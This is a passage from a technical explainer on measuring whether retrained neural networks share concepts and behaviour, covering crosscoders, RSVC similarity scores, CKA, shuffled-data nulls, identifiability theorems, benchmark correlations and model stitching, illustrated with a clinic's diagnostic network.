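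One cause is the penalty on the length of each direction. Suppose a concept has a coefficient of 1 and contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.1 to the base model's. Deleting the base direction adds $0.1^2=0.01$ to the squared error. If the penalty is 0.2 per unit of length, deleting it also reduces the penalty by $0.2\times0.1=0.02$. Training therefore shrinks the direction to zero even though the base model has the concept. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

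The other cause, latent decoupling, occurs when a crosscoder represents the same content with different concepts in the two models. In the simplest case, two concepts are active on the same inputs, but one has a direction only in the base model and the other only in the chat model. A single shared concept would reconstruct the activations equally well. But if the coefficient is 3 and each direction has length 1, the penalty is proportional to $3\times(1+1)=6$ for the shared concept and to $3\times1+3\times1=6$ for the separate ones, so training does not favor the shared concept.

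Minder and colleagues devised a check called latent scaling. It takes the direction of a supposedly chat-only concept, multiplied by its coefficient on each input, and finds the number $\beta$ by which to multiply this contribution to fit the base model's activations best. It then does the same for the chat model and computes

$$\nu=\frac{\beta_{\text{base}}}{\beta_{\text{chat}}}.$$

A ratio near 0 supports the claim that the concept is exclusive to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is about equally present in both models. Repeating the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations and on the reconstruction error distinguishes the two causes, because decoupled concepts show up in the reconstruction and shrunken ones in the error.

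They also trained a crosscoder without the penalty on length. This version, BatchTopK, keeps only a fixed number of the strongest concepts across a batch of inputs, so using two concepts where one would do leaves room for fewer others. Most of the concepts it marked as chat-only passed the check.

To test whether those concepts mattered, the researchers added some of them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. The half that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's normal output on the first few tokens of a reply, and the other half closed only 6%. The researchers studied the middle layers of small models, and they couldn't tell a new concept from an old one that had begun to respond to different inputs. Still, an owner who uses a crosscoder to look for lost concepts should choose the BatchTopK version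 and run the scaling check on the results.

### Concepts that do not explain the output

A stable extraction may still describe the network's decisions badly. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja tested seven extraction methods on a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into about 100 categories. Each method supplied five concepts per category and the importance of each concept. They multiplied each concept's coefficient by its importance, added the results for each category and converted the totals into probabilities. They measured the error as half the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities and the network's own, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

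No method had an error close to zero. The best, an SAE, had an error of 0.195. CRAFT, which RSVC uses to extract concepts, had an error of 0.878, hardly better than the 0.883 for random concepts with random importance. But the category with the highest CRAFT total was still the network's top category for 90.6% of the photographs.

These two results are compatible because an explanation can identify the network's top category but give almost no information about how far ahead that category is. For example, if the network gives one category a probability of 0.9 and that category's total is only slightly higher than those of 100 others, the top category is right but the error is about 0.89.

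The error does not carry over directly to RSVC's importance scores, because RSVC calculates importance with the network's real head rather than simply adding up weighted coefficients. But one of the reasons Kumar and Ahuja give for the errors also applies to RSVC. CRAFT finds the concepts for a class using only images of that class, and those concepts may reconstruct the activations of other images poorly. Extracting more concepts does not reliably fix this, since CRAFT improved only slightly or got worse on at least one measure of error as the number of concepts rose.

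### Reading 0.85 against a baseline

Suppose the clinic uses RSVC to predict an important concept of its old network from the new network's activations and gets a similarity of 0.85. It needs the same-model baseline to interpret this score. The table gives the squared correlations for two possible baselines. Each squared correlation is the share of the variation in the coefficients that the prediction explains.

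| | Baseline of 0.87 | Baseline of 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the old network | 76% | 96% |
| Predicted from the new network | 72% | 72% |
| Difference | 3 points | 24 points |

With a baseline of 0.87, the new network does nearly as well as the old one, but this is only weak evidence that the networks agree. The method can't predict 24% of the variation even from the network that the concept came from, and a real difference could be hidden in that 24%. With a baseline of 0.98, the method works almost perfectly on the old network, so its limits can't explain the 24-point difference. The new network probably represents the concept less well, though a change of seed alone might have had the same effect.

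The baseline uses the same set of concepts throughout, so it doesn't measure how much the extraction varies from run to run. To measure that, the clinic would have to extract concepts from the old network several times, with different random starts, and compute the score for each set. If the average similarity to the new network ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 across these extractions, a fall from 0.85 to 0.83 after the next retraining would mean very little.

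With SAEs, the clinic could go further and keep only the concepts that reappear in nearly every extraction. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from the concepts that reappeared most often across runs. After brief further training, these SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones. If a concept that reappears this consistently has no counterpart in the new network, chance variation between extractions is a much less likely explanation.

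### Chance similarity and shared subspaces

The same-model baseline shows how high a score can realistically go. A shuffled-data null shows how high it could get by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, keep one network's activations in place, shuffle the order of the inputs in the other's and recompute the score. In the clinic's case, the old network's activation for photograph 12 might then line up with the new network's activation for photograph 77. After $K$ shuffles, the probability of getting a score at least as high as the real one by chance is estimated as

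$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one}}{K+1}.$$

If none of 199 shuffles reaches the real score, $p$ is 1/200, or 0.005.

Measures such as CKA have a high chance level in wide layers with few inputs. It rises further when researchers compare many pairs of layers and report only the best. Gröger and colleagues recommend repeating that selection in every shuffle used to estimate the chance level. When they corrected earlier results this way, most of the apparent trend towards greater similarity between larger vision and language models disappeared for measures like CKA, but agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbours remained.

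RSVC's quick alternative, the maximum correlation, is also the highest result from several comparisons. With ten unrelated concepts, it would average about 0.05 with 800 independent patches and about 0.17 with 80. Patches from the same photograph are not independent, so the true chance levels are probably higher. To estimate them, the clinic should shuffle whole photographs, keeping the patches of each one together. A retrained network will nearly always score above chance because both networks learned the same task, so such a score shows only that they have something in common.

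If many individual concepts fail to match, the clinic can check whether they span the same subspace as a group. For two extractions from one network, it can measure how much of the second set's directions lies within the space spanned by the first. In the three-dimensional example, all of it does. But a large subspace also contains much of a random direction by chance. In a layer with 768 neurons, a random 300-dimensional subspace contains on average 300/768, or 39%, of a random direction's squared length. The unstable concepts in GPT-2 had an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's, so only an overlap well above 60% would be informative.

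If the two networks were trained from different random weights, the clinic would first have to fit a map from one network's activations to the other's. Even then, its doctors couldn't tell from a shared subspace whether the new network has a separate concept for small haemorrhages, because infinitely many sets of directions span the same subspace (Ahtesham and Zhong, 2026, *Invariant Atoms*).

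## Does sharing concepts imply sharing behaviour, or the reverse?

Even if the clinic could compare concepts perfectly, without noise from the extraction or the regression, the old and new networks might get a perfect similarity score and still produce different outputs, or produce identical outputs while using different concepts. The network trained without waterbirds kept a high concept similarity despite losing about a quarter of its correct answers. Flaws in the measurement could explain that result, but they can't explain mismatches between concepts and outputs in networks small enough to work out by hand.

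### Same hidden layer, different outputs

Two linear networks, the adder and the subtractor, each have two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. In both, the first layer copies the inputs $(x_1,x_2)$ into the hidden layer, and the head outputs a weighted sum of the two hidden values. The head's weights, called the readout, are (1, 1) in the adder and (1, −1) in the subtractor. For the input (1, 1), both networks have the hidden activation (1, 1), but the adder outputs 2 and the subtractor outputs 0.

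Every representational measure gives this pair a perfect score, because the hidden layers are identical for all inputs. If each neuron counts as a concept, both networks have both concepts to the same degree. They differ only in how they use the second concept, which raises the adder's output and lowers the subtractor's. Their outputs agree on inputs that lack this concept, such as (1, 0).

Comparing the concepts' importance in the two networks would reveal the difference. For the input (1, 1), the concepts contribute 1 and 1 to the adder's output, and 1 and −1 to the subtractor's. But RSVC calculates a concept's importance only for the network it came from, so the owner would have to find the matching concept in the other network and compare the two values. Real networks can differ this way too, as the language models in Ognev and colleagues' study did.

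### Same outputs, different hidden layers

Now suppose the task is to output $x_1$, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. One network has the hidden layer $(x_1,0)$ and a second has $(x_1,x_2)$. With the readout $(1,0)$, both output $x_1$ for every input, although the second network has a concept that the first lacks. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the linear CKA between the hidden layers is $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. If the second network multiplies $x_2$ by ten in its hidden layer, CKA drops to about 0.01 and the outputs don't change.

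RSVC would give $x_2$ no importance here because the readout does not use it, so the owner could dismiss the mismatch. The mismatch is harder to dismiss with a third network, whose hidden layer is $(x_1+x_2,\;x_2)$ and whose readout is (1, −1). The readout subtracts $x_2$ again, so the output is still $x_1$. For the input (1, 1), the neurons hold 2 and 1 and contribute 2 and −1 to the output. If the extraction treats each neuron as a concept, the second concept is important and has no counterpart in the lean network. Low similarity and high importance together are normally the best reason to investigate a concept, but here an investigation would find no difference in behaviour.

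Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every set of weights with which a two-layer linear network can reach the lowest possible error on its training data. The first layer must have the form

$$W_1=Q\sqrt S\,V^{\top}+\Gamma_1P_i+\Gamma_2P_u.$$

The first term carries the information needed for the task. $V^{\top}$ selects the relevant directions of the input, $\sqrt S$ weights them by how strongly the best solution depends on them, and $Q$ can be any map that places them in the hidden layer without losing any. $P_i$ selects directions that occur in the training data but don't help with the task, such as $x_2$, and $P_u$ selects directions that never occur there. $\Gamma_1$ and $\Gamma_2$ can place these directions anywhere in the hidden layer, provided the head can cancel any irrelevant content from $\Gamma_1$ that overlaps with relevant content,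 as the third network's head does.

This leaves the hidden layer largely unconstrained. For a small task of placing items in a hierarchy, the researchers found optimal weights for which the hidden activations formed a picture of an elephant. They then took a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden neurons that recognised handwritten digits, and altered its hidden activations for 1,024 training images to look like a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same, so churn was zero on the training images, though it may not have been on new ones.

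### Which differences a measure ignores

Some of these differences disappear under a suitable measure. For any invertible table $T$, the replacement

$$W_1\to TW_1,\qquad W_2\to W_2T^{-1}$$

leaves the network's outputs unchanged, because $T^{-1}$ in the head undoes $T$ in the hidden layer. A regression can learn $T^{-1}$ too, so it still predicts the original activations perfectly. CKA starts from the similarities between inputs, $H^{\top}H$, where each column of $H$ is one input's hidden activation. These become $H^{\top}T^{\top}TH$, which is generally different unless $T$ is a rotation or reflection.

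For example, the adder could store $(x_1,10x_2)$ and use the readout $(1, 0.1)$. Its outputs would not change, and a regression between its stored values and the original ones would explain 100% of the variation in either direction, but their linear CKA would be about 0.71.

RSVC lies between the two because it penalizes regression weights. Suppose a concept's coefficients have a standard deviation of 1, and the new network stores the concept in a single neuron at less than a twentieth of that strength. With $\lambda=0.1$, the penalty removes the neuron from the regression and the concept appears to be missing, even if the new head makes up for the weak signal with a large weight.

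Ignoring more transformations doesn't make a similarity measure a better guide to behaviour. In simulations, Braun and colleagues let linear networks drift at random among weights that solve a task equally well, then used regression to predict one network's hidden layer from another's. Predictions were slightly better on average when both networks computed the same function, but accuracy depended much more on whether the predicting network stored irrelevant inputs. A network that stores nearly all its inputs can predict the hidden layers of networks that compute quite different functions, while one that stores little is a poor predictor of a network that stores more, even if their outputs are identical.

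A high RSVC score from the clinic's new network to its old one may therefore mean only that the new network retains a lot of information. Even perfect scores in both directions would not distinguish the adder from the subtractor.

### Noise in the weights favours lean networks

If hidden layers can vary so much without changing a network's behaviour, it is surprising that separately trained networks resemble each other at all. Braun and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that lean networks better tolerate small random errors in their weights.

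The three networks have identical outputs, but random errors in their readout weights affect them differently. Suppose each readout weight has an independent random error with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. For the input (1, 1), the lean network's hidden activation is (1, 0), so only the first error reaches the output and the expected squared error is $\sigma^2$. The fuller network's activation is (1, 1), so both errors reach the output and the expected squared error is $2\sigma^2$. The third network's activation is (2, 1), so its expected squared error is $(2^2+1^2)\sigma^2=5\sigma^2$.

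Errors in the first layer also matter, and a large readout amplifies them. With suitably scaled noise in both layers and $P$ training examples, the expected loss is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2+c\right),$$

where $X$ holds the training inputs and $c$ does not depend on which of the optimal weights the network has. The first term measures the size of the hidden activations and the second the size of the readout. Keeping the total as small as possible means removing irrelevant content from the hidden layer and balancing the sizes of the two layers. All the networks that achieve this have the same hidden activations on the training data, apart from a rotation or reflection, so CKA between any two of them is 1.

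Neither robustness to input noise nor accuracy on new data has this effect, because the lean and fuller networks compute the same function. They therefore give the same output for a noisy or unfamiliar input, whatever their hidden layers contain.

The researchers checked the result on digit-recognising networks trained from eight different starting points. They added neurons that the head ignored, duplicated neurons while halving their outgoing weights, or rescaled neurons and corrected for it in the next layer. None of these changes affected the outputs, but the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals as noise in the weights increased. Duplication did the least harm because the errors in the two copies partly averaged out.

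Training methods that keep weights small push networks towards these lean solutions, but Braun and colleagues did not analyse any particular training method. Their theorems show what is possible, but not how much of this freedom retrained networks use. The two DINO networks that differed only in their fine-tuning seed had a similarity of 0.89, which suggests that networks with the same pretrained weights don't use much of it.

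### A theorem that seems to say the opposite

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. The theorem uses both terms in a special sense, so the adder and subtractor are not a counterexample, although they look like one.

Two hidden layers $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are representationally similar in this sense if neither contains information about the input $X$ that the other lacks:

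$$I(X;Z_2\mid Z_1)=0\quad\text{and}\quad I(X;Z_1\mid Z_2)=0.$$

The expression $I(X;Z_2\mid Z_1)$ is the amount by which learning $Z_2$ reduces uncertainty about $X$ for someone who already knows $Z_1$. The layers are functionally similar for a task if the same equations hold with the correct answer $Y$ in place of $X$. When the answer depends only on the input, a layer that adds nothing about the input cannot add anything about the answer:

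$$I(Y;Z_2\mid Z_1)\le I(X;Z_2\mid Z_1)=0.$$

The same argument works with the layers swapped, which completes the proof.

The adder and subtractor satisfy both definitions because their hidden layers are identical. An ideal head for any task could get the same answers from either layer. Their outputs differ because their heads differ, and Almudévar and Ortega state that the predictions of arbitrary heads need not agree. Braun and colleagues instead use "function" to mean what a network computes with its actual head.

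| Pair | Same outputs? | Same information about the input? | Same information about the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adder and subtractor | no | yes | yes |
| Lean and fuller network | yes | no | yes |

The theorem also requires the old and new layers to contain identical information, and a score slightly below 1 gives no comparable guarantee. For example, if the new layer has lost only the feature that indicates small haemorrhages, a regression might still explain 99% of the variation in the old layer, but no head could use the new layer to detect small haemorrhages.

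Real heads also can't use every kind of information. Almudévar and Ortega therefore count only *usable* information, which a chosen family of predictors can extract. Their practical score is

$$S(Z_1\to Z_2)=1-\frac{\min_{\psi}\operatorname{MSE}\big(Z_2,\psi(Z_1)\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(Z_2)},$$

where $\psi$ can be any predictor in the family and MSE is the mean squared error. This is the share of variation explained, and the final score is the lower of the two directions.

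A larger family of predictors can raise the score but never lower it. For example, suppose one network stores a quantity $x$, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and another stores $x^3$. A linear predictor explains 84% of the variation in either direction, while a family that includes cubes and cube roots explains all of it. Neither figure is more correct in general, but if a linear head or probe will use the layer, the linear score is the relevant one. RSVC's penalised regression is closer to the linear predictor than to the flexible family. In the experiments, CKA closely followed the score for a smaller family, whose predictors can only rotate and rescale the activations ($R^2=0.94$).

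The experiments covered 58 vision networks and 12,459 pairs of layers. To measure functional similarity, the researchers trained a connector from a layer of one network to the later layers of a second, then divided the combined network's accuracy by the second network's original accuracy. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability that this ratio exceeded 0.95 also approached 1. Many pairs with low representational similarity also exceeded 0.95, as the theory allows.

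These results provide little evidence about churn, because the ratio compares accuracies, and equally accurate networks can disagree on many inputs. The newly trained connector can also correct differences between the networks, whereas an owner who installs a retrained network uses it with its own head, without a connector.

The theory also implies that if two layers hold the same information about five grades of eye disease, they hold the same information about whether to refer the patient, provided the grade determines the referral. Layers that hold the same information about referral may still differ in what they hold about the grade. Almudévar and Ortega saw this pattern on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes that form 20 broader groups. Pairs of layers almost always scored at least as high on the groups as on the classes.

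### Nearly identical outputs

The lean and fuller networks show that identical outputs don't guarantee matching concepts. Under some conditions, though, identical outputs do guarantee closely related activations. Nelson and colleagues proved one such result. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from another, which covers networks that score each class by multiplying the last hidden activation by a vector for that class, then convert the scores into probabilities. If two such networks have equally wide last hidden layers and give the same probabilities for every input, an invertible linear map converts one network's last hidden-layer activations into the other's.

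The result requires *diversity*, which means that the activations and the class vectors, measured from a reference point, must each use every dimension of the layer. The fuller network fails this condition because its readout never uses $x_2$. Diversity is possible only if there are more classes than dimensions. GPT-2 easily meets this requirement because it has about 50,000 output tokens and far fewer neurons in its last layer. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet can't meet it because it has 2,048 neurons and only 1,000 classes. The clinic's network is even further from meeting it because it has only a handful of diagnoses.

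Retrained networks never have exactly the same outputs, so the practical question is whether a small difference in outputs implies a small difference in activations. Nielsen and colleagues measure the difference in outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_y p(y\mid x_i)\log\frac{p(y\mid x_i)}{p'(y\mid x_i)},$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the two networks' probabilities for class $y$. It is zero if they always agree. They prove that for any limit above zero, however small, there are networks with a divergence below it whose last hidden layers no linear map can convert into each other.

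Their construction is easy to reproduce with four classes and a two-dimensional layer. Both networks space the classes 90° apart around a circle, but network A uses the order truck, car, ship, horse, and network B uses the order truck, ship, car, horse. The class vectors have length $\rho$, and each input's activation has length 1 and points in the direction of its class vector. Trucks are then opposite ships in A but opposite cars in B. A linear map keeps opposite points opposite, so no linear map can turn one arrangement into the other.

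| Length $\rho$ | Probability of the right class | KL divergence | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.015 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.9998 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

The networks always predict the same class, so churn is zero in every row. As $\rho$ grows, both assign almost all the probability to the correct class, so the difference in which wrong class they rate least likely barely affects the divergence. The hidden activations don't change, so CKA stays at 0.5 and the best linear regression still explains only half the variation.

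Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in real networks. They narrowed the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 to two dimensions and trained it repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. In one run, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another they lay between cars and horses. The two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the similarity of their last layers was only 0.55 on a scale where linearly equivalent layers score 1. This pair shows that networks with nearly equal performance can have different activations. It doesn't show that networks with nearly equal outputs can, because the KL divergence between the two was about 1.1, far larger than the values in the table.

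Two dimensions are also too few for four classes to be equally far from one another. In three dimensions, the classes can sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and exchanging cars and ships is then a reflection, which both CKA and regression are invariant to. Layers with hundreds of neurons have room for such arrangements, so the problem is probably milder in ordinary networks.

An owner who wants to draw conclusions about activations from outputs should at least compare the probabilities of unlikely classes. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance that includes these classes by using the logarithms of the probabilities, so a change from 0.001 to 0.0001 is as large as one from 0.1 to 0.01. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, and other conditions similar to diversity hold, the dissimilarity of two layers with $M$ dimensions is at most $2M\varepsilon$. Since dissimilarity has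 a maximum of about 1, this bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$. This threshold is 0.25 for the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 networks, whose distance was about 1.55, and about 0.001 for a layer of 512 neurons, so few real pairs are likely to meet it.

### Equal accuracy from different concepts

Equal accuracy is a much weaker requirement than equal outputs, so it leaves even more room for models to use different concepts. A task's *Rashomon set* is the set of all models that perform almost equally well on it. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for very different members of this set among concept bottleneck models. Such a model first predicts named concepts, such as "stripes" or "paws", and then chooses a class from those predictions alone. Researchers can therefore compare the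 models' concepts by name, without an extraction step that might give different results each time.

Feng and colleagues trained ten models together and rewarded them for predicting different concept values for the same image. A model belonged to the Rashomon set if its combined error on classes and concepts was at most 0.03 above that of a reference model, which corresponds to about 1.5 percentage points on each. On animal photographs, one model recognised beavers partly by their small size and chewing teeth, while another relied mostly on what beavers lack, such as stripes and the ability to fly.

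The researchers listed the ten most important concepts for each model and counted how many different concepts appeared across the lists. There were 59 for the models trained to differ and 43 for ordinary models that differed only in seed, whereas ten identical lists would have contained 10. The concept predictions of the ordinary models were fairly similar, with average cosine similarities of 0.80 and 0.85 in tests on two pairs of easily confused species. Like the adder and subtractor, these models seem to share many concepts but weight them differently. The counts may overstate the differences in weighting, because a tiny change in importance can move a concept from tenth place to eleventh and off the list.

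Models of similar accuracy also differed in how equally they treated groups of people. Ten such models learned to recognise wavy hair in photographs of celebrities. Among celebrities who had wavy hair, the gap between a model's recognition rates for young people and for others ranged from 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points, depending on the model.

This is good evidence that models can reach the same accuracy on a task using very different concepts. It is weaker evidence about ordinary retraining, because Feng and colleagues deliberately trained their models to be different. It also doesn't show that the models had equal outputs, since they disagreed often enough for the researchers to use disagreement as a sign that a human should check the image.

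### Do similarity scores track output differences?

The theorems rule out guarantees, but a similarity score could still be a useful guide if similar activations usually went with similar outputs. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested this for 24 representational measures, using 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (items joined by links).

For each design and dataset, the researchers trained ten networks with different seeds. The BERT language models also started from differently pretrained weights. For each of the 45 pairs of networks, the researchers measured the similarity of the last hidden layers and three differences in outputs: the gap in accuracy, the churn, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. They then calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders, between the similarity and each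 difference. A correlation of 1 would mean that the most similar pair had the smallest difference in outputs, the next most similar pair had the next smallest, and so on.

The table gives correlations with the Jensen–Shannon divergence for one network design in each field.

| Measure | Graphs (GraphSAGE) | Text (BERT) | Images (ResNet-18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Linear regression | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
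| Distance correlation | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| RSA | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Best of the 24 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Worst of the 24 | −0.18 | −0.32 | −0.41 |

Distance correlation works much like CKA but starts from the distances between inputs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the rank order of the similarities between inputs. Jaccard similarity finds each input's ten nearest neighbours in both networks and measures how much the two groups overlap. Based on all the designs and datasets, Klabunde and colleagues recommend the following measures for tracking output differences: Jaccard similarity for images, distance correlation for text and RSA for graphs.

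Even a correlation of 0.5 leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the values roughly follow a normal distribution, then of any two pairs of networks, the pair with the higher similarity score also has the smaller output difference about two times in three. The correlations are also uncertain, because each network belongs to nine of the 45 pairs, so one unusual network can affect many pairs.

Correlations with differences in accuracy were weaker. The best for the same three designs were 0.42, 0.35 and 0.36, and CKA's correlation for BERT was only −0.06.

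A measure that works for one task may fail for another. CKA had a correlation of 0.51 with agreement in predictions when BERT was used to classify film reviews as positive or negative, but −0.01 when it was used to determine whether one sentence followed from another.

The measures were often better at detecting large, deliberate changes in training. In one test, coloured dots in the training images indicated the correct class with varying reliability, much as the pink square did in the eider experiment. CKA separated the resulting groups of ResNet-18s perfectly. Two networks trained with equally reliable dots were always more similar than two trained with dots of different reliability. CKA did much worse on BERT models trained with a comparable clue in the text, scoring 0.38 where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.29. A measure can therefore detect an important change in training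 and still be poor at ranking networks that differ only in seed.

Most of these measures compare one layer at a time. In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) combine several. For each layer, they convert the similarities between inputs into a table of probabilities of stepping from one input to another, then multiply these tables together. Two inputs count as close only if a likely chain of steps through all the chosen layers connects them. On the film reviews, the combined version of distance correlation had a correlation of 0.74 with output differences for SmolLM2, a larger language model than BERT, compared with 0.57 for the last layer alone. For BERT, the combined version did worse than the last layer alone, at 0.38 compared with 0.51. The best choice of layers also varied with the test, so an owner without output differences to check against might not know which layers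 to combine.

The combined version of CKA also did better on unfamiliar inputs, which are harder for an owner to test directly. Khandait and Gerken used BERT models that differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, and measured how strongly similarity correlated with differences in accuracy on two sets of unusually difficult sentences. The correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.41 for sentences with antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for sentences with numbers. Both correlations are still too low for similarity to predict how a particular pair of networks will differ.

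Neither benchmark includes RSVC or another concept-based measure. Linear regression is the measure most similar to RSVC's score, and its results in the table are mixed. RSVC could do better because it focuses on a few concepts per class and measures their importance, or worse because it treats each class separately. The clinic's supplier could test this by training ten networks with different seeds and comparing concept similarity with churn across the 45 pairs. If the correlation were 0.2, a rise in concept similarity from 0.85 to 0.90 would give the clinic almost no reason to expect fewer changed diagnoses.

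## What does swapping concepts or layers between networks show?

The similarity scores that Klabunde and colleagues tested tracked differences in outputs only loosely. One likely reason is that such scores count every internal difference, whether or not it affects the output. Researchers can identify the differences that do affect it by intervening, which means changing one thing inside a network, leaving the rest alone and checking whether the output changes. Suppose the clinic's network has a concept for the camera's date stamp, and the concept is strongest in the most severe cases. The network may rely on the stamp, or the hospital with the sickest patients may own the camera that prints it. The concept correlates with severity either way, but deleting it from the activations changes the diagnoses only if the network relies on it.

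Researchers can compare two networks by putting part of one network's internal activity into the other. The results can contradict similarity scores in both directions. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) trained small networks to read a row of symbols and then produce the same number of responses. Some were recurrent networks, which carry a running summary from one symbol to the next, and others were transformers. CKA and RSA scores suggested that the hidden states of the two kinds were more alike than the swaps did. Swaps between the two kinds mostly failed because the transformers recount the earlier symbols at every step, so a new hidden state at one step doesn't change the count at the next. In the input layers of recurrent networks that differed only in random seed, RSA was low but the swaps worked.

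### Replacing one concept

RSVC includes an intervention called the replacement test, which uses the concept coefficients $U_1$ and directions $W_1$ of network 1, and the coefficients $\hat U_{2\to1}$ that the regression predicts from network 2's activations. For each concept $i$, the test has five steps:

1. Copy $U_1$.
2. Overwrite column $i$ of the copy with column $i$ of $\hat U_{2\to1}$, and leave the other concepts' columns as they are.
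3. Multiply the altered table $\bar U$ by $W_1$ to rebuild the activations, $\bar A=\bar U W_1$.
4. Run network 1's head on $\bar A$ to get a score for every class.
5. Record the class with the highest score.

The test then repeats these steps with $\hat U_{1\to1}$, the coefficients predicted from network 1's own activations, as a same-model baseline. It compares the two runs by the average distance between their rebuilt activations, the average KL divergence between their outputs, and the share of inputs that get the same prediction in both.

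Suppose a layer of three neurons has the concepts $(2,0,1)$ and $(0,3,1)$, and a patch has the coefficients 2 and 1. The head uses the first neuron as the score for "blue jay" and the second for "magpie". The test replaces the first concept's coefficient.

| | Predicted from network 1 | Predicted from network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First concept's coefficient | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Rebuilt activation | (3.8, 3, 2.9) | (2, 3, 2) |
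| Scores for blue jay and magpie | 3.8 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Probability of blue jay | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Prediction | blue jay | magpie |

The activations are 2.0 apart, the KL divergence is 0.38 and the predictions differ. If the layer also had a concept $(0,0,2)$, an error of 0.9 in its coefficient would move the activation almost as far, by 1.8, but it wouldn't change the outputs because the head ignores the third neuron.

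Kondapaneni and colleagues found that, in their four pairs of networks, the further a concept's similarity fell below its same-model baseline, the more replacing it changed the activations. The outputs also diverged more as similarity fell, but only if the concept was important. Changes in the predicted class depended on both similarity and importance. For example, ResNet-50 could not reproduce ViT-S's concept for mixed fruit, and replacing that concept noticeably changed ViT-S's outputs.

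Part of this result follows from the definitions, since importance already measures how much a concept contributes to the output. But the test does rule out the possibility that low correlations came entirely from errors on patches where the concept made no difference to the output, in which case even important concepts could have had low similarity without affecting the output. The trends are shown only in plots and have a different shape for the vision transformers, so the results don't provide a formula for converting a loss of similarity into a change in output.

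Such a formula may not work for every pair of networks, because a similarity that is harmless in one pair may be too low in another. The concepts of the DINO and MAE networks lost less similarity than those of the other three pairs, but replacing them changed the outputs by about as much. Kondapaneni and colleagues could not tell whether the pretraining or the data caused this sensitivity, because DINO and MAE were also the only pair that classified birds instead of the varied objects in ImageNet. The data seem a plausible cause, since many bird species look alike and a small change in one concept could change which species the network predicts.

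### What the replacement test leaves out

The test replaces one concept at a time, so it can't measure how errors combine. If the predicted class leads by 0.5 points and each of ten replacements lowers the lead by 0.1, no single replacement changes the prediction, but all ten together do. Errors can also cancel out. Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that most differences between networks come from the joint effect of many moderately similar, moderately important concepts. The test shows that such concepts have individual effects, but it doesn't measure their joint effect. Replacing every column at once would test the conclusion directly with hardly any extra computation.

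The test also never runs network 2's head, so it only estimates what network 1 would do with information from network 2. An owner wants to know how network 2 itself will behave. The adder and the subtractor would pass perfectly even though they give different answers, because the concepts of each can be predicted from the other's without error.

Finally, both runs start from rebuilt activations, which lack everything that the ten concepts fail to capture. The head may therefore behave differently in the test than it does on real activations. An owner could reduce this problem by starting from the real activation $a$ and changing only the concept in question:

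$$\bar a=a+(\hat u_i-u_i)\,w_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the concept's real coefficient, $\hat u_i$ the predicted one and $w_i$ its direction. This version keeps whatever the factorisation missed.

### Joining two networks

Model stitching swaps whole layers instead of concepts. It connects the early layers of one network, the sender, to the later layers of another, the receiver. The two networks' activations use different axes, so a small connector translates between them. The connector is usually an affine map, $T(a)=Ma+b$, which can mix, stretch and shift the sender's activations but can't do much other computation. In convolutional networks, the same map applies at every position in the image. Both networks' weights stay fixed.

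There are two main ways to choose the connector. Direct matching makes the translated activations as close as possible to the receiver's own:

$$\min_T\ \operatorname{mean}\lVert T(a_1(x))-a_2(x)\rVert.$$

Here $a_1(x)$ and $a_2(x)$ are the sender's and the receiver's activations for input $x$. Task-loss matching instead makes the stitched network perform well:

$$\min_T\ \operatorname{mean}\ \ell\big(g_2(T(a_1(x))),\,y\big),$$

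where $g_2$ stands for the receiver's later layers, $y$ is the correct answer or the receiver's own output, and $\ell$ is the loss, which measures the error. Direct matching resembles RSVC's regression, except that it predicts the whole activation instead of a few concepts. The usual score is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiver's.

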